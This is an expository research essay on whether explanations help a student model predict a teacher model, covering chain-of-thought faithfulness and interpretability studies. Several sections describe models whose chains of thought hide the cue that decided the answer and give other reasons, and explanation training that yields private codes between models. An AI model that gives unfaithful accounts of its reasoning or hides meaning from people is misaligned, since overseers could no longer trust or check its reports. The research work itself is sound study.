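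Some networks can't learn even from perfect explanations. In *Quantifying the Intrinsic Usefulness of Attributional Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, Teufel, Torresi and Friederich (2023) trained students to classify graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. A rule, rather than a trained teacher, labeled a graph "active" if it contained a red and yellow star and "inactive" if it contained a red and green ring, so highlighting the star or ring was a perfect explanation.

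They trained three designs of student on 100 graphs, with and without the highlights, and repeated this 25 times. The highlights raised the median accuracy of one design by 12 points. The other two gained 2 points and 1 point, neither statistically significant. Those two had barely learned to reproduce the highlights. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their scores for highlighting the graphs' points rose from 0.55 to 0.59 and from 0.59 to 0.61, while the successful design's score rose from 0.64 to 0.94. An experimenter who tried only the two weaker designs would have found no significant benefit from explanations that were entirely correct.

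Choosing a stronger student does not always help. In the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, all five students gained from every teacher's explanations, except that GPT-5 mini, one of the two strongest students, did not gain from those of Qwen 3 0.6B.

### Students who already predict well

Suppose a lender approves 98% of applicants and refuses only those who are bankrupt. A student who always predicts approval is right 98% of the time. If the lender truthfully explains its rule, the student's accuracy rises to 100%, a gain of only two percentage points.

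The benefit of a partly useful explanation would be hard to detect. Among 500 applicants, the student makes 10 mistakes. If an explanation corrects five of them and causes no new ones, the gain is one percentage point, which is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard (p = 0.06 in a sign test). The NSG of 0.5 looks more impressive, but it is based on the same five applicants.

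The ceiling on the gain depends on the test questions as well as the student. If the experimenter picks applicants so that half are bankrupt, the student who always predicts approval scores 50%, and the same explanation adds 50 points. Hase and Bansal similarly balanced their counterfactual test so that the model's output changed for half of the edited inputs.

Teufel and colleagues saw a ceiling effect when they gave their successful student more training data. With 500 graphs instead of 100, it reached about 98% accuracy with or without the highlights, so the 12-point gain disappeared even though the highlights were as accurate as before. Teufel and colleagues therefore recommend making the task hard enough that a student can't solve it alone, and they warn against treating the gain as an absolute measure of quality.

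### True explanations that do not cover the change

An explanation can be true of the original input and still give no guidance about the changed one. In one item from Hase and Bansal, a model labeled a review that called a film "bittersweet" positive. The edited review said "teary" instead and had two other substitutions, and the model labeled it negative. Anchor, one of the explanation methods, finds a rule that predicts the model's output with high probability whenever the rule applies. Its rule for the original review was that the word "bittersweet" makes the label positive. That may well be true, but it doesn't apply to a review without the word. After reading explanations from the various methods, participants predicted the new label correctly in only 7 of 13 responses.

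An explanation may also mislead readers by what it omits. Suppose a lender requires both a high income and an approved postcode, and tells a successful applicant that it approved her because of her income. This is true, since it would have refused her on a low income. But a student who reads this explanation will probably expect her to be approved in any postcode, and will be wrong if the test changes her postcode to one the lender doesn't approve. *Would this change your answer?*, a 2026 paper on explanations of language models' behavior, describes similar cases in which a chain of thought gives no incorrect cause, yet a reader cannot predict the model's action from it.

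Much of the dispute over chains of thought concerns omissions like this. In a common test, experimenters add a cue, such as the remark about a Stanford professor, and select the cases where the model switches to the cued answer. They call the chain of thought unfaithful if it doesn't mention the cue. The simulation test that Hase and Potts use would usually give the same result, because the student would have little reason to expect a different answer without the cue.

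Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A short text has to leave out much of a language model's computation, which is spread across many parts of the network. They reproduced the usual finding with three small models, in which at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the cue that had changed the answer. They then looked for signs that these chains were faithful in other respects.

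One check was to replace the whole chain of thought with an ellipsis. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. Another check was to make the model unlearn individual reasoning steps. For Llama-3.2-3B, unlearning at least one step changed the answer in half or more of the testable cases.

They also tested whether the chain of thought carried the cue's influence. Let $p_h(x, c)$ be the probability that the model gives the cued answer to prompt $x$ after chain of thought $c$. If $c_h$ is the chain it writes when the cue is present, the indirect effect is

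$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big].$$

They pasted the chain written under the cue into a prompt without the cue. When the cue was the professor's remark, this measurably raised the probability of the cued answer for all three models, even though the chains did not mention the professor.

These results show that the text affects the answer, but not that the text gives the model's real reasons. If a model picks option B because of the professor and then invents arguments for B, those arguments will also push it toward B when someone pastes them into another prompt.

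Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model would mention the cue if it had more chances. They sampled 128 chains per question and, among the $n$ that gave the cued answer, counted the $c$ that mentioned the cue. The probability that at least one of $k$ chains mentions it is then

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over questions. With the professor's remark, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 at $k = 16$, while two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With less conspicuous cues, such as an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, the figure hardly rose for any of the three. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a model which mentions the cue in some samples is probably giving incomplete accounts in the others.

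The figure of 0.9 is less impressive than it sounds, because one mention among 16 chains counts as a success. If every chain had the same chance of mentioning the professor, a chance of about 13% would be enough to produce that figure, and someone who read a single chain would miss the cue 87% of the time. The measurement is also unreliable, because a language model judged whether each chain mentioned the cue, and only 36% of the mentions it reported matched the researchers' own annotations. A single false report could therefore count as a success. The researchers repeated the ellipsis and unlearning checks on chains that contained none of the cue's words, and their conclusions held, but this does not correct the 0.9 figure.

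Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, defend a stricter standard. They agree that a faithful chain of thought need not include every internal computation, but say it must include all the critical causes of the answer. A cue that changes the answer is one of these causes. They call a chain actively misleading if it gives other reasons for the answer instead. They acknowledge Zaman and Srivastava's warning that cue tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous.

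Barez and colleagues are more lenient about unreported shortcuts, which they say make a chain of thought "lossy, not false". One of their examples is Claude's account of adding 36 and 59. Their description seems too generous here, because the account also included carrying a 1, a step that did not appear in the trace of Claude's computation.

The two sides disagree partly about what "faithful" means, but both could accept a narrower reading of a simulation result. If students fail to predict how the model will answer once the cue is removed, the explanation probably did not disclose the cue's influence. That omission is serious if the cue decided the answer, but it does not show that the factors the explanation mentioned were false or unimportant.

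### The null results of 2020 and 2023

Early simulation studies found little benefit from explanations. In Hase and Bansal's main experiment, 32 undergraduates gave 2,166 responses about two models, one that classified movie reviews and one that predicted incomes from census records. The researchers compared five explanation methods, including LIME, Anchor and a prototype method that shows the reader a similar known case.

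They reported 20 comparisons, grouping the same responses once by type of data and once by type of test. Two were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points on the income records, and prototypes raised it by 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation. Even these results are tentative, because about one comparison in 20 would look significant by chance if no method worked. The other 18 comparisons had margins of error of about 8 to 13 points either way, so they could easily have missed a true gain of five points and do not show that the methods failed. The crowdworker study by Pruthi and colleagues, which found no significant differences, was even smaller.

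ALMANACS, a benchmark that Mills and colleagues introduced in 2023, was much larger. It has yes-or-no questions on 12 topics related to AI safety, such as power seeking and moral dilemmas. The teachers were two small language models, and the student was GPT-4. For each new question, GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with the teacher's probability of answering yes to each, then predicted that probability for the new question. In the explanation conditions, each of the ten examples came with an explanation, but the new question did not.

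If $y$ is the teacher's probability of answering yes and $\tilde{y}$ is the student's prediction, the error on one question is

$$y \log \frac{y}{\tilde{y}} + (1-y) \log \frac{1-y}{1-\tilde{y}}.$$

Predicting 0.6 when the true probability is 0.8 gives an error of about 0.09. The table shows the average error for each teacher, where lower is better.

| Explanation | Flan-Alpaca (3 billion parameters) | Vicuna (7 billion parameters) |
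|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Teacher's written explanation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No method helped consistently. Some had large effects on single topics, and Vicuna's written explanations raised the error on questions about situational awareness from 0.12 to 0.27. Ten human students who worked on a sample of the questions also showed no clear overall benefit.

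A ceiling effect can't explain this result, since the student's errors left room for improvement. GPT-4 had also been able to use true information about the artificial teacher, although that teacher's five-variable formula is much simpler than a language model. The explanations therefore probably lacked information that carried over to new questions, though they could still be correct. The attention and integrated gradients explanations, for example, listed the 25 most influential tokens without stating whether each one pushed the teacher toward yes or no, so even a correct list could be of little use for prediction.

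Mills and colleagues call simulatability a necessary condition for faithfulness and completeness, because a totally faithful and complete explanation would allow accurate prediction. This is reasonable if the explanation has both properties and the student can use it, but an explanation that is faithful and incomplete can fail the test.

### Why the 2026 results were positive

Mayne and colleagues found gains for all 18 of their teachers, and several differences in design could explain the contrast. The most obvious is that their estimates were more precise, with margins of error of about one point or less. Most of the gains they reported would have been too small for Hase and Bansal to detect reliably.

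In the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, students could also see the explanation while making their prediction, and it concerned a very similar question. In ALMANACS, the student had to generalize from explanations of ten other questions, and the researchers deliberately chose templates on which this was difficult. In Hase and Bansal's 2020 forward test, participants could not look back at the 16 explained examples, and some found them hard to remember. Their counterfactual test was closer to the 2026 design. Averaged over the five methods, accuracy rose by about 6 points in the counterfactual test and by only 0.2 in the forward test. The counterfactual figure is imprecise, but it falls within the range that Mayne and colleagues found.

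The gain from explanations also depends on what the student knows without them. The students in ALMANACS had ten of the teacher's answers to similar questions, and could infer from them how the teacher tended to respond. Those in the 2026 study had only one answer, which left more errors for the explanations to correct, such as the students' tendency to predict too many changes.

The explanations had changed. Hase and Bansal mostly tested word weights, rules and similar cases, while Mayne and colleagues used written accounts that often named the factors behind a decision. ALMANACS also included written explanations, but from weaker models. Model size alone can't explain the difference, because Gemma 3 4B, with about as many parameters as the smaller ALMANACS teacher, had the highest NSG of any teacher in the 2026 study.

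Finally, the large gains in 2026 came from language models acting as students. The volunteers in Hong and Roth's study improved by only two points, so the newer results do not overturn the earlier findings about people. They also do not show which design change mattered most, because the students, teachers, explanations and questions all changed together.

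## Testing simulation scores where the true reasons are known

A false explanation can produce a large gain, and a true one can produce none. To measure how often either happens, researchers need explanations they already know to be true or false. Mayne and colleagues remark that true explanations of a language model can't be observed in practice, which is fair for ordinary models. But researchers can build models whose reasons they fixed themselves, or collect pairs of explanations in which one is very probably truer than the other.

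### Diagnosticity

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, started from the fact that standard measures of faithfulness contradict each other. For one sentence from a film review, one measure ranked LIME's word scores the best of four methods and another ranked them the worst. To decide which measures to trust, they defined the diagnosticity of a measure $F$ as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

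$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that explanation $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that the measure scores $u$ as more faithful. With enough pairs, the share that the measure ranks correctly estimates $D$.

The definition seems circular, because testing the measure requires already knowing which explanation is more faithful. Chan and colleagues therefore require only that each pair be ordered correctly with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, and prove that the resulting estimate is off by less than $\varepsilon$, apart from sampling error. If up to 5% of the pairs are misordered, a measured diagnosticity of 77% means a true value between 72% and 82%.

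The more faithful explanation in each pair used word scores from LIME or a similar method that examines the model, while the less faithful one gave every word a random score. The test used 8,000 pairs for each of three datasets and two kinds of text classifier. Comprehensiveness had the highest average diagnosticity, at 77% for BERT and 76% for the other classifier. Sufficiency averaged 74% and 75%.

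The worst measure tests whether deleting the single most important word changes the model's label. It scored 8% and 10%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The low scores come from ties, which count as failures, rather than from systematic error. Deleting one word rarely changes the label, so both explanations usually get the same score.

Chan and colleagues did not test any measure that uses a student. Random word scores would also be an easy test for such a measure. In the student-teacher experiment on movie reviews, the five highlighting methods beat random highlights in 14 of the 15 comparisons tabulated earlier, although some of the differences were tiny. A better test would use a false explanation that sounds plausible, like the lender's claim that it decides by income.

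### How far a gain should raise confidence

Diagnosticity is defined for pairs of explanations, but someone who reads a model's explanation usually has only one and wants to know how much more to trust it after seeing a gain. Let $G$ be the event that the explanation produces a gain. As with two rival accounts of a teacher, seeing a gain multiplies the odds of faithfulness by the likelihood ratio, $P(G \mid \text{faithful}) / P(G \mid \text{unfaithful})$.

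Suppose 100 of 200 explanations are faithful, and 90 of the faithful ones and 70 of the unfaithful ones produce a gain. The likelihood ratio is 90/70, or about 1.3. Of the 160 explanations with a gain, 90 are faithful, so a gain raises the probability that an explanation is faithful from 50% to only 56%. If just 10 of the unfaithful explanations had produced a gain, the probability would have risen to 90%.

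With the original numbers, the absence of a gain is stronger evidence than a gain. Of the 40 explanations that produce no gain, only 10 are faithful, so seeing no gain lowers the probability that an explanation is faithful from 50% to 25%.

Diagnosticity can badly understate how informative a yes-or-no measure is. With the same numbers, if we pair faithful and unfaithful explanations at random, the measure ranks 27% of pairs correctly (0.9 × 0.3), ranks 7% the wrong way round, and ties on the other 66%. Its diagnosticity is 27%, below the 50% expected from a coin flip, even though the measure does carry information. Counting each tie as half a success would give 60%.

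Nobody knows the real likelihood ratio for simulation gains, but the swapped explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study allow a related calculation. If a student predicts 72% of a teacher's answers correctly without an explanation, the average NSGs for the GPT-5 family imply 82.1% accuracy with the teacher's own explanations and 80.9% with those of other models. Each correct prediction then multiplies the odds that an explanation is the teacher's own by about 1.015, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.94. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 would take more than 6,000 predictions on average. Researchers can collect that many when studying a whole model, but nobody can ask that many useful questions about one explanation.

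This ratio compares the teacher's own explanations with borrowed ones, but a borrowed explanation may also be true of the teacher. The ratio for true against false explanations could therefore be much higher. Measuring it requires explanations known to be false.

### Editing a model's knowledge

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edit the facts stored in a model to produce explanations known to be faithful or unfaithful. They edit one copy of a model so that it gives Berlin as the capital of France, and another so that it gives London. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital of France. "Berlin is the capital" is a faithful explanation of the first copy's answer but not of the second's.

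They built four tasks in this way:

- In fact checking, both copies reject a true statement, each because of a different false belief.
- In the analogy task, the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" with a country. One copy can rely on Paris being the capital of France, and the other only on its being a French city.
- In object counting, the model says how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, and it is still two for a copy that classes countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture.
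- In multi-step reasoning, the edit changes one fact in a chain without changing the conclusion. For instance, Genghis Khan has seven or eleven children instead of sixteen, which in each case is more than Julius Caesar's three.

In the main experiments, they edited the models by stating the new facts in the prompt and wrote the explanations to highlight the difference between the copies. They then tested seven measures on two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. One of the measures was a simulation score with a small Llama model as the student. The table gives the lowest and highest diagnosticity of each measure over the eight combinations of task and model. CC-SHAP has two rows because it works for both explanations written after the answer and chains of thought.

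| Measure | What it checks | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Whether the explanation corrects a student's prediction | 0.005 | 0.077 |
| Word insertion | Whether the explanation mentions an added word that changed the answer | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | Whether the same input words influence the answer and the explanation | 0.345 | 0.898 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | The same | 0.318 | 0.939 |
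| Early answering | Whether cutting the chain of thought short affects the answer | 0.286 | 0.752 |
| Filler tokens | Whether replacing the chain of thought with dots affects the answer | 0.266 | 0.824 |
| Adding mistakes | Whether errors in the chain of thought affect the answer | 0.405 | 0.599 |
| Paraphrasing | Whether the answer survives rewording of the chain of thought | 0.509 | 0.609 |

No measure was reliably better than chance. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring significantly above 0.5 in five of the eight cases. The simulation score was close to zero throughout, and it stayed at or below 0.020 when Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test with Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters.

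Simulation's poor result follows almost entirely from the benchmark's design. The student predicts the answer to the question the explanation is about. Its prompt has the form "If Berlin is the capital of France, is Paris the capital of France?", and the unfaithful version has London in place of Berlin. A competent student answers no both times, so both explanations get the same score, and the benchmark counts the tie as a failure. A perfect student would produce a tie on every pair and give simulation a diagnosticity of zero.

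Zaman and Srivastava show how much ties can matter by scoring the chain-of-thought measures in two ways. For Qwen on fact checking, the diagnosticity of the filler-tokens measure was 0.008 when they recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.824 when they recorded how far the answer's probability moved. They did not report a graded version of the simulation score. The experiment therefore confirms that predicting the answer being explained can't separate two explanations that support it, but leaves open whether counterfactual questions could.

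The edits also establish the true reasons less firmly than they seem to. In fact checking, an unedited model would answer yes, so the edit must have caused the answer of no. In the other three tasks, the unedited model should give the same answer as the edited copies. For example, a model that did not use its new belief about countertops would still count two fruits, so the supposedly unfaithful explanation could be the true one. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by testing whether each copy found the matching explanation more probable than the other one. It did for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogy pairs. Passing this check is only modest evidence, because a fact stated in the prompt makes text that repeats it more probable, whether or not the model used the fact to answer.

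### Explanations with no information about the teacher

Simulation scores can also be tested with an explanation known to contain nothing about how the teacher works. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) built one in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* for text classifiers, such as a model that infers a person's occupation from a short biography. The students were language models that saw explanations linking each class to concepts (groups of words describing patterns inside the teacher) and then predicted the labels of new texts.

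Some versions of the test replaced the class names with labels such as Class_0 to stop the students from classifying the biographies themselves. Poché and colleagues added an explanation that gave each class's own name as its only concept, linking Class_0 to "surgeon", for example. It scored higher than every concept-based method they tested. The explanation gave the student the meanings of the labels, so the student could classify the biographies by itself. This is a form of label leakage, although the explanation leaks the meanings of the labels rather than the teacher's answer to any particular question.

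The students also did well when the class names were visible and they had no explanations or examples at all. On several datasets they matched more than 70% of the teacher's outputs, even though the teacher was wrong on half of the test items. A student that always gave the correct label would have scored 50%, so these students must have reproduced at least 40% of the teacher's mistakes. Balancing a test between right and wrong outputs, as Hase and Bansal did, therefore doesn't remove everything that a student can predict from its own knowledge. (The students had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones may behave differently.)

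This is a warning that the likelihood ratio's $P(G \mid \text{unfaithful})$ term can be high in a badly chosen test. Researchers can't derive a general figure from it, because nobody knew how faithful the competing explanations were. Poché and colleagues recommend that every anonymized test include an explanation that only leaks labels, so that researchers can see how high it scores.

### An experiment that would measure the diagnosticity of a gain

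No published study seems to have measured how often a true explanation gets a higher counterfactual simulation gain than a plausible false one. Researchers could test this with the lender example by training one model to decide loans by income and another to decide by postcode. They would change income and postcode separately to check that each model had learned its rule. They would then pick applicants on whom the two models agree and write two explanations of each decision, one citing income and the other citing postcode.

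Students would see the decision and one of the explanations, then predict what the model would decide about changed applications. Each explanation is true of one model and false of the other, so it is used once as the faithful explanation and once as the unfaithful one. If one explanation is clearer or more persuasive, that advantage cancels out.

The test would have to use the same questions for both explanations. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* instead derives its test questions from the claims in each explanation, and describes the resulting score as a form of precision. That method is useful for checking those claims, but it results in easier questions for a cautious explanation than for a specific one. The test would also need several questions per applicant, since a single right-or-wrong prediction would produce too many ties.

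The researchers could run the test once with pairs of real applications and once with pairs that differ only in income or only in postcode. The earlier example suggests that diagnosticity would be much higher with the second set. They could also add two models that compute the same function in different ways, with an accurate description of each. The two descriptions should produce equal gains, however many questions the researchers ask.

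### Models trained to hold known preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted reasons by training, and asked models to report them as numbers. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute got a random weight $\omega_i$ between −100 and 100, and the character prefers the option $o$ with the higher total

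$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i,$$

where $o_i$ is the option's normalized value on attribute $i$. If Macbeth's weight for ceiling height is −70, he dislikes high ceilings.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights in the training data. Each model then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. The estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, so that the models could not look back at their own choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they weighted each attribute.

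| Correlation between reported weights and weights used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without preference training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After preference training | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Unplanted preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Unplanted preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models' results show that common sense was not enough to guess the planted weights. For the third row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half, so the models had not seen the right answers for the characters in the test. The last two rows cover new characters for whom the models had no special training. Those reports are harder to interpret because the models presumably used some common sense to choose a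 cereal for Jean Valjean, and could have reported sensible weights the same way.

A correlation of 0.54 sounds moderate, but such reports would help a student considerably. Suppose that the attributes of the two options vary independently and that the model always follows its weights. If we treat the correlation $r$ as the cosine of the angle between the reported weights and the real ones, a student who applies the reported weights agrees with the model on a share of choices equal to about

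$$1 - \frac{\arccos r}{\pi}.$$

Agreement would be 68% for $r = 0.54$, 77% for $r = 0.75$, and 50% for completely uninformative weights. A student without the report could only guess, so for $r = 0.54$ the gain would be 18 points and the NSG 0.36, about as high as the best scores in Mayne and colleagues' study. Under these idealized conditions, a more accurate report always produces a larger gain, so the gain would be a good measure of accuracy.

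The condition that attributes vary independently is important. If larger condos always had more rooms, every choice could still be predicted from a report that confused size with number of rooms, much as income stood in for postcode in the lender's case.

The experiment establishes facts about behavior more than about mechanism. The weights come from the models' choices, so a report that ceiling height counts for −70 would be equally accurate for any process that made the same choices. It is a claim about factors, and here the researchers could check it because they varied the factors and had chosen the weights themselves. (Such known preferences are not necessary for training better explanations. Hase and Potts point out that their own method relies only on observed behavior.)

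Plunkett and colleagues call the weights internal processes but are cautious about what the reports show. They did not test whether the models were introspecting. In learning to choose like Macbeth, the models may also have learned to describe him correctly without inspecting their own decision-making.

### Predicting what happens inside the model

Asking the student to predict internal events narrows the gap between behavior and mechanism. Two networks that give the same answers may react differently when altered, as the networks classed as Clock and Pizza did when researchers removed some of their circles. An explanation that describes the wrong mechanism could then lead the student to wrong predictions, even if it let the student predict every answer correctly.

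Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to make such predictions. One of their tasks is close to a student-teacher test. The explainer model describes a feature, a direction in the target model's internal activity, and another model uses the description to predict where in a text the feature will be active. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to describe its own features, scored 0.45 on features it had not seen in training, compared with 0.34 for copying the description of the most similar training feature.

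The reference descriptions used for training scored only 0.43, so the known truth in this task is only approximate. Li and colleagues inspected 100 cases in which a separate judge had scored the trained model's description zero. Poor reference descriptions caused over 40% of these failures, and clear mistakes by the trained model caused about 27%. Even a good description indicates only when a feature is active, not what the feature contributes to an answer.

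Another of their tasks, activation patching, does concern causes. The researchers run the target model on "Paris is the capital of" and on "Rome is the capital of". They then repeat the Paris run, replacing the internal activity at one word and in one block of layers with the activity from the Rome run. If the answer changes from France to Italy, the replaced activity affected it. The explainer is given the Paris prompt, the location of the replacement and the inserted activity, and predicts whether the answer will change and what it will be. Li and colleagues balanced the examples so that the answer changed in about half of them.

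In the table, an exact match requires both parts of the prediction to be right. The last column gives an average F1 score, out of 100, that measures only whether the explainer correctly predicted a change.

| Target model | Explainer | Exact match (%) | Change or no change (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained without the inserted activity | 59.9 | 76.5 |
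| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 48.6 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained without the inserted activity | 45.2 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 41.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 3.2 | 31.4 |

The best explainer for each target was a trained copy of that target, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that models have privileged access to their own internals. But Qwen predicted its own outcomes better without being shown the inserted activity than Llama predicted them with it, which complicates this interpretation. Part of Qwen's advantage may come from reproducing its own answers, since an exact match requires naming the answer even when the replacement leaves it unchanged.

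Much of the success also seems to reflect general regularities. In the test set for Llama, replacing the activity at the end of the subject ("Paris") in the first eight layers changed the answer in 449 of 478 cases, while replacing it at a word such as "capital" in the last eight layers changed the answer in only 22 of 370. Based on Li and colleagues' published counts, a lookup table that always predicted the more common training outcome for that kind of word and block of layers would have an F1 score of about 74. That matches the trained explainer without the inserted activity and is only 3 or 4 points below the full version.

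These regularities are still facts about the mechanism. They suggest that the model extracts the subject's identity in its early layers and no longer depends on it at that position in later ones. An explainer that has learned them has information about how the target works that the target's answers alone would not reveal. But this information is about the target in general, and it adds only slightly to what the explainer has learned about the particular computation it is asked to explain.

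The task is also narrow in that the prompts are short factual statements with a handful of answer options, and each replacement covers a quarter of the layers. The explainer is a separately trained copy, while the target stays fixed, so the results don't show that an ordinary model's own account of its reasoning is accurate. Li and colleagues say that such descriptions must always be checked by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. In a third task, the explainer predicted how the target's answer would change if a hint were removed from the prompt. Qwen was exactly right in 83.4% of cases when predicting its own answers, and Llama was exactly right in 58.1% when predicting Qwen's, but this task again tests the prediction of outputs from inputs.

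None of these experiments measures a simulation gain for an explanation of an answer. To do that, researchers would give a student the teacher's explanation, ask it to predict the effects of internal changes, and compare its accuracy with that of a student without one. Modular addition would be a good place to start, because the two algorithms have different weak points. In the Pizza algorithm, the scores from a circle become very small when the two numbers are almost opposite each other on it, so a network reduced to a few circles should fail mainly on such pairs. Only a student who had read an accurate description, rather than one saying that the network adds angles, could predict which sums would go wrong.

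A gain on this test would be better evidence of mechanistic faithfulness than a gain on answers, but only for the parts of the mechanism that the chosen changes affect.

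## What happens when explanations are trained to raise the student's accuracy

Most of the gains so far come from explanations that were not adjusted to suit the student. Training explanations to raise the simulation score makes that score weaker evidence of faithfulness. Suppose a faithful explanation leads the student to a correct prediction 90% of the time and an unfaithful one 20% of the time. A correct prediction then multiplies the odds of faithfulness by 4.5. Now suppose the writer can try 16 unfaithful explanations on the student and keep one that works. If the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds 97% of the time. A correct prediction is then almost no evidence of faithfulness, because faithful explanations could hardly succeed more often.

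Training does this kind of search on a large scale. It rewards whatever makes the student's predictions correct, which may be a more faithful explanation, but may also be a private code between teacher and student or a change in the teacher's own answers.

### Training the explainer and leaving the teacher alone

*Learning to Scaffold* turned Pruthi and colleagues' test into a training method. As in that test, the explanations were highlights that students saw only while learning. The explainer combined the teacher's attention heads, components that each produce their own attention weights, and learned how much each head should count. For the movie-review teacher, it had only 48 numbers to learn.

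The method has two levels of optimization:

$$\theta^*(\phi) = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L_{\text{sim}}(S_\theta(x), T(x)) + \beta\, L_{\text{expl}}(E_S(x), E_\phi(x))\big]$$

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[L_{\text{sim}}(S_{\theta^*(\phi)}(x'), T(x'))\big]$$

On the first line, the student $S_\theta$ learns to match the outputs of the teacher $T$, which stays fixed throughout, and to make its own highlights $E_S$ resemble the explainer's highlights $E_\phi$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight on this resemblance. The second line adjusts the explainer so that a student trained on its highlights predicts the teacher's outputs better on other inputs, without seeing any highlights. Solving this exactly would mean training a new student after every adjustment, so the researchers alternated single training steps for the student and the explainer.

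With 500 training reviews, students given no explanations agreed with the teacher on 81.7% of test reviews, and students given the trained explanations agreed on 91.5%. The best of five untrained methods reached 84.8%. With 2,000 reviews, the trained explanations raised agreement from 84.8% to 92.8%, but explanations from the teacher's last layer of attention did nearly as well, at 91.5%. On an image task, the gains were only 0.8 to 1.9 points. As in the original experiment, much of the gain on reviews could come from students learning to judge sentiment, since this teacher was right about 91% of the time.

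The researchers then compared the highlights with words that people had marked in other reviews. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the trained highlights scored 0.73 and a plain average of all heads scored 0.68. In the image task, three volunteers preferred the trained explanations. Both checks measure plausibility, and neither tests whether removing the highlighted material changes the teacher's output. Each head's weights record something the teacher computed, but training favored the heads that helped the student. A head that picks out words like "awful" would help the student even if the rest of the teacher did not use it. The researchers advise caution about judging explanations by simulation alone.

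An explainer with more freedom can do worse. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) trained an explainer and a student together. For each input, the explainer picked out a few words, and the student had to recover a classifier's output from them. Label leakage was a risk, so they banned very common words and hid the classifier's output from the explainer most of the time. They also rewarded the explainer for predicting the classifier's internal state.

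They then gave the chosen words to people. On movie reviews, the machine student recovered 98.5% of the outputs and people recovered 97%, from fewer than three words on average. On SNLI, where the classifier judges the logical relation between two sentences, the machine recovered 93.5% and people only 58%. When ordinary attention chose the words, the machine recovered 76.5% and people 72%. Joint training therefore raised the machine's score on SNLI by 17 points and lowered people's by 14.

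People named the right label 83% of the time from human-chosen highlights of the same average length, so the shortness of the explanations doesn't account for their low score. More likely, the explainer and its student had learned associations that meant little to people. *Learning to Scaffold* reports that this kind of training sometimes produced explainers that leaked the label by selecting only punctuation or common words. Its own explainer has less capacity for such codes because it uses the same 48 numbers for every review.

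### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts's method, Counterfactual Simulation Training, trains the teacher. This language model writes the reasoning and gives the answer, so training can change both.

Each round starts with pairs of inputs, such as a question with a fake answer key and the same question without it. The teacher answers both versions, and a student model uses the teacher's reasoning about the first to predict the teacher's answer to the second. Every question has two answer options. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the six training cues changed the answers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 35% of the time.

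If the student's prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the teacher rewrites the reasoning, with up to ten attempts, until the student predicts correctly. The rewriter knows the teacher's answers with and without the cue. If the cue changed the answer, the rewriter's instructions require the text to argue strongly for the answer the teacher gives without the cue, then state that it is changing its answer because of the cue. If the cue did not change the answer, the text must state that the cue had no influence. The final answer stays the same, so the method does not discourage the model from following cues.

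The loss for a question $x$ is

$$L = -R \log p_\theta(r^+, y^+ \mid x) \; - \; \lambda R \log\big(1 - p_\theta(r^-, y^- \mid x) + \epsilon\big).$$

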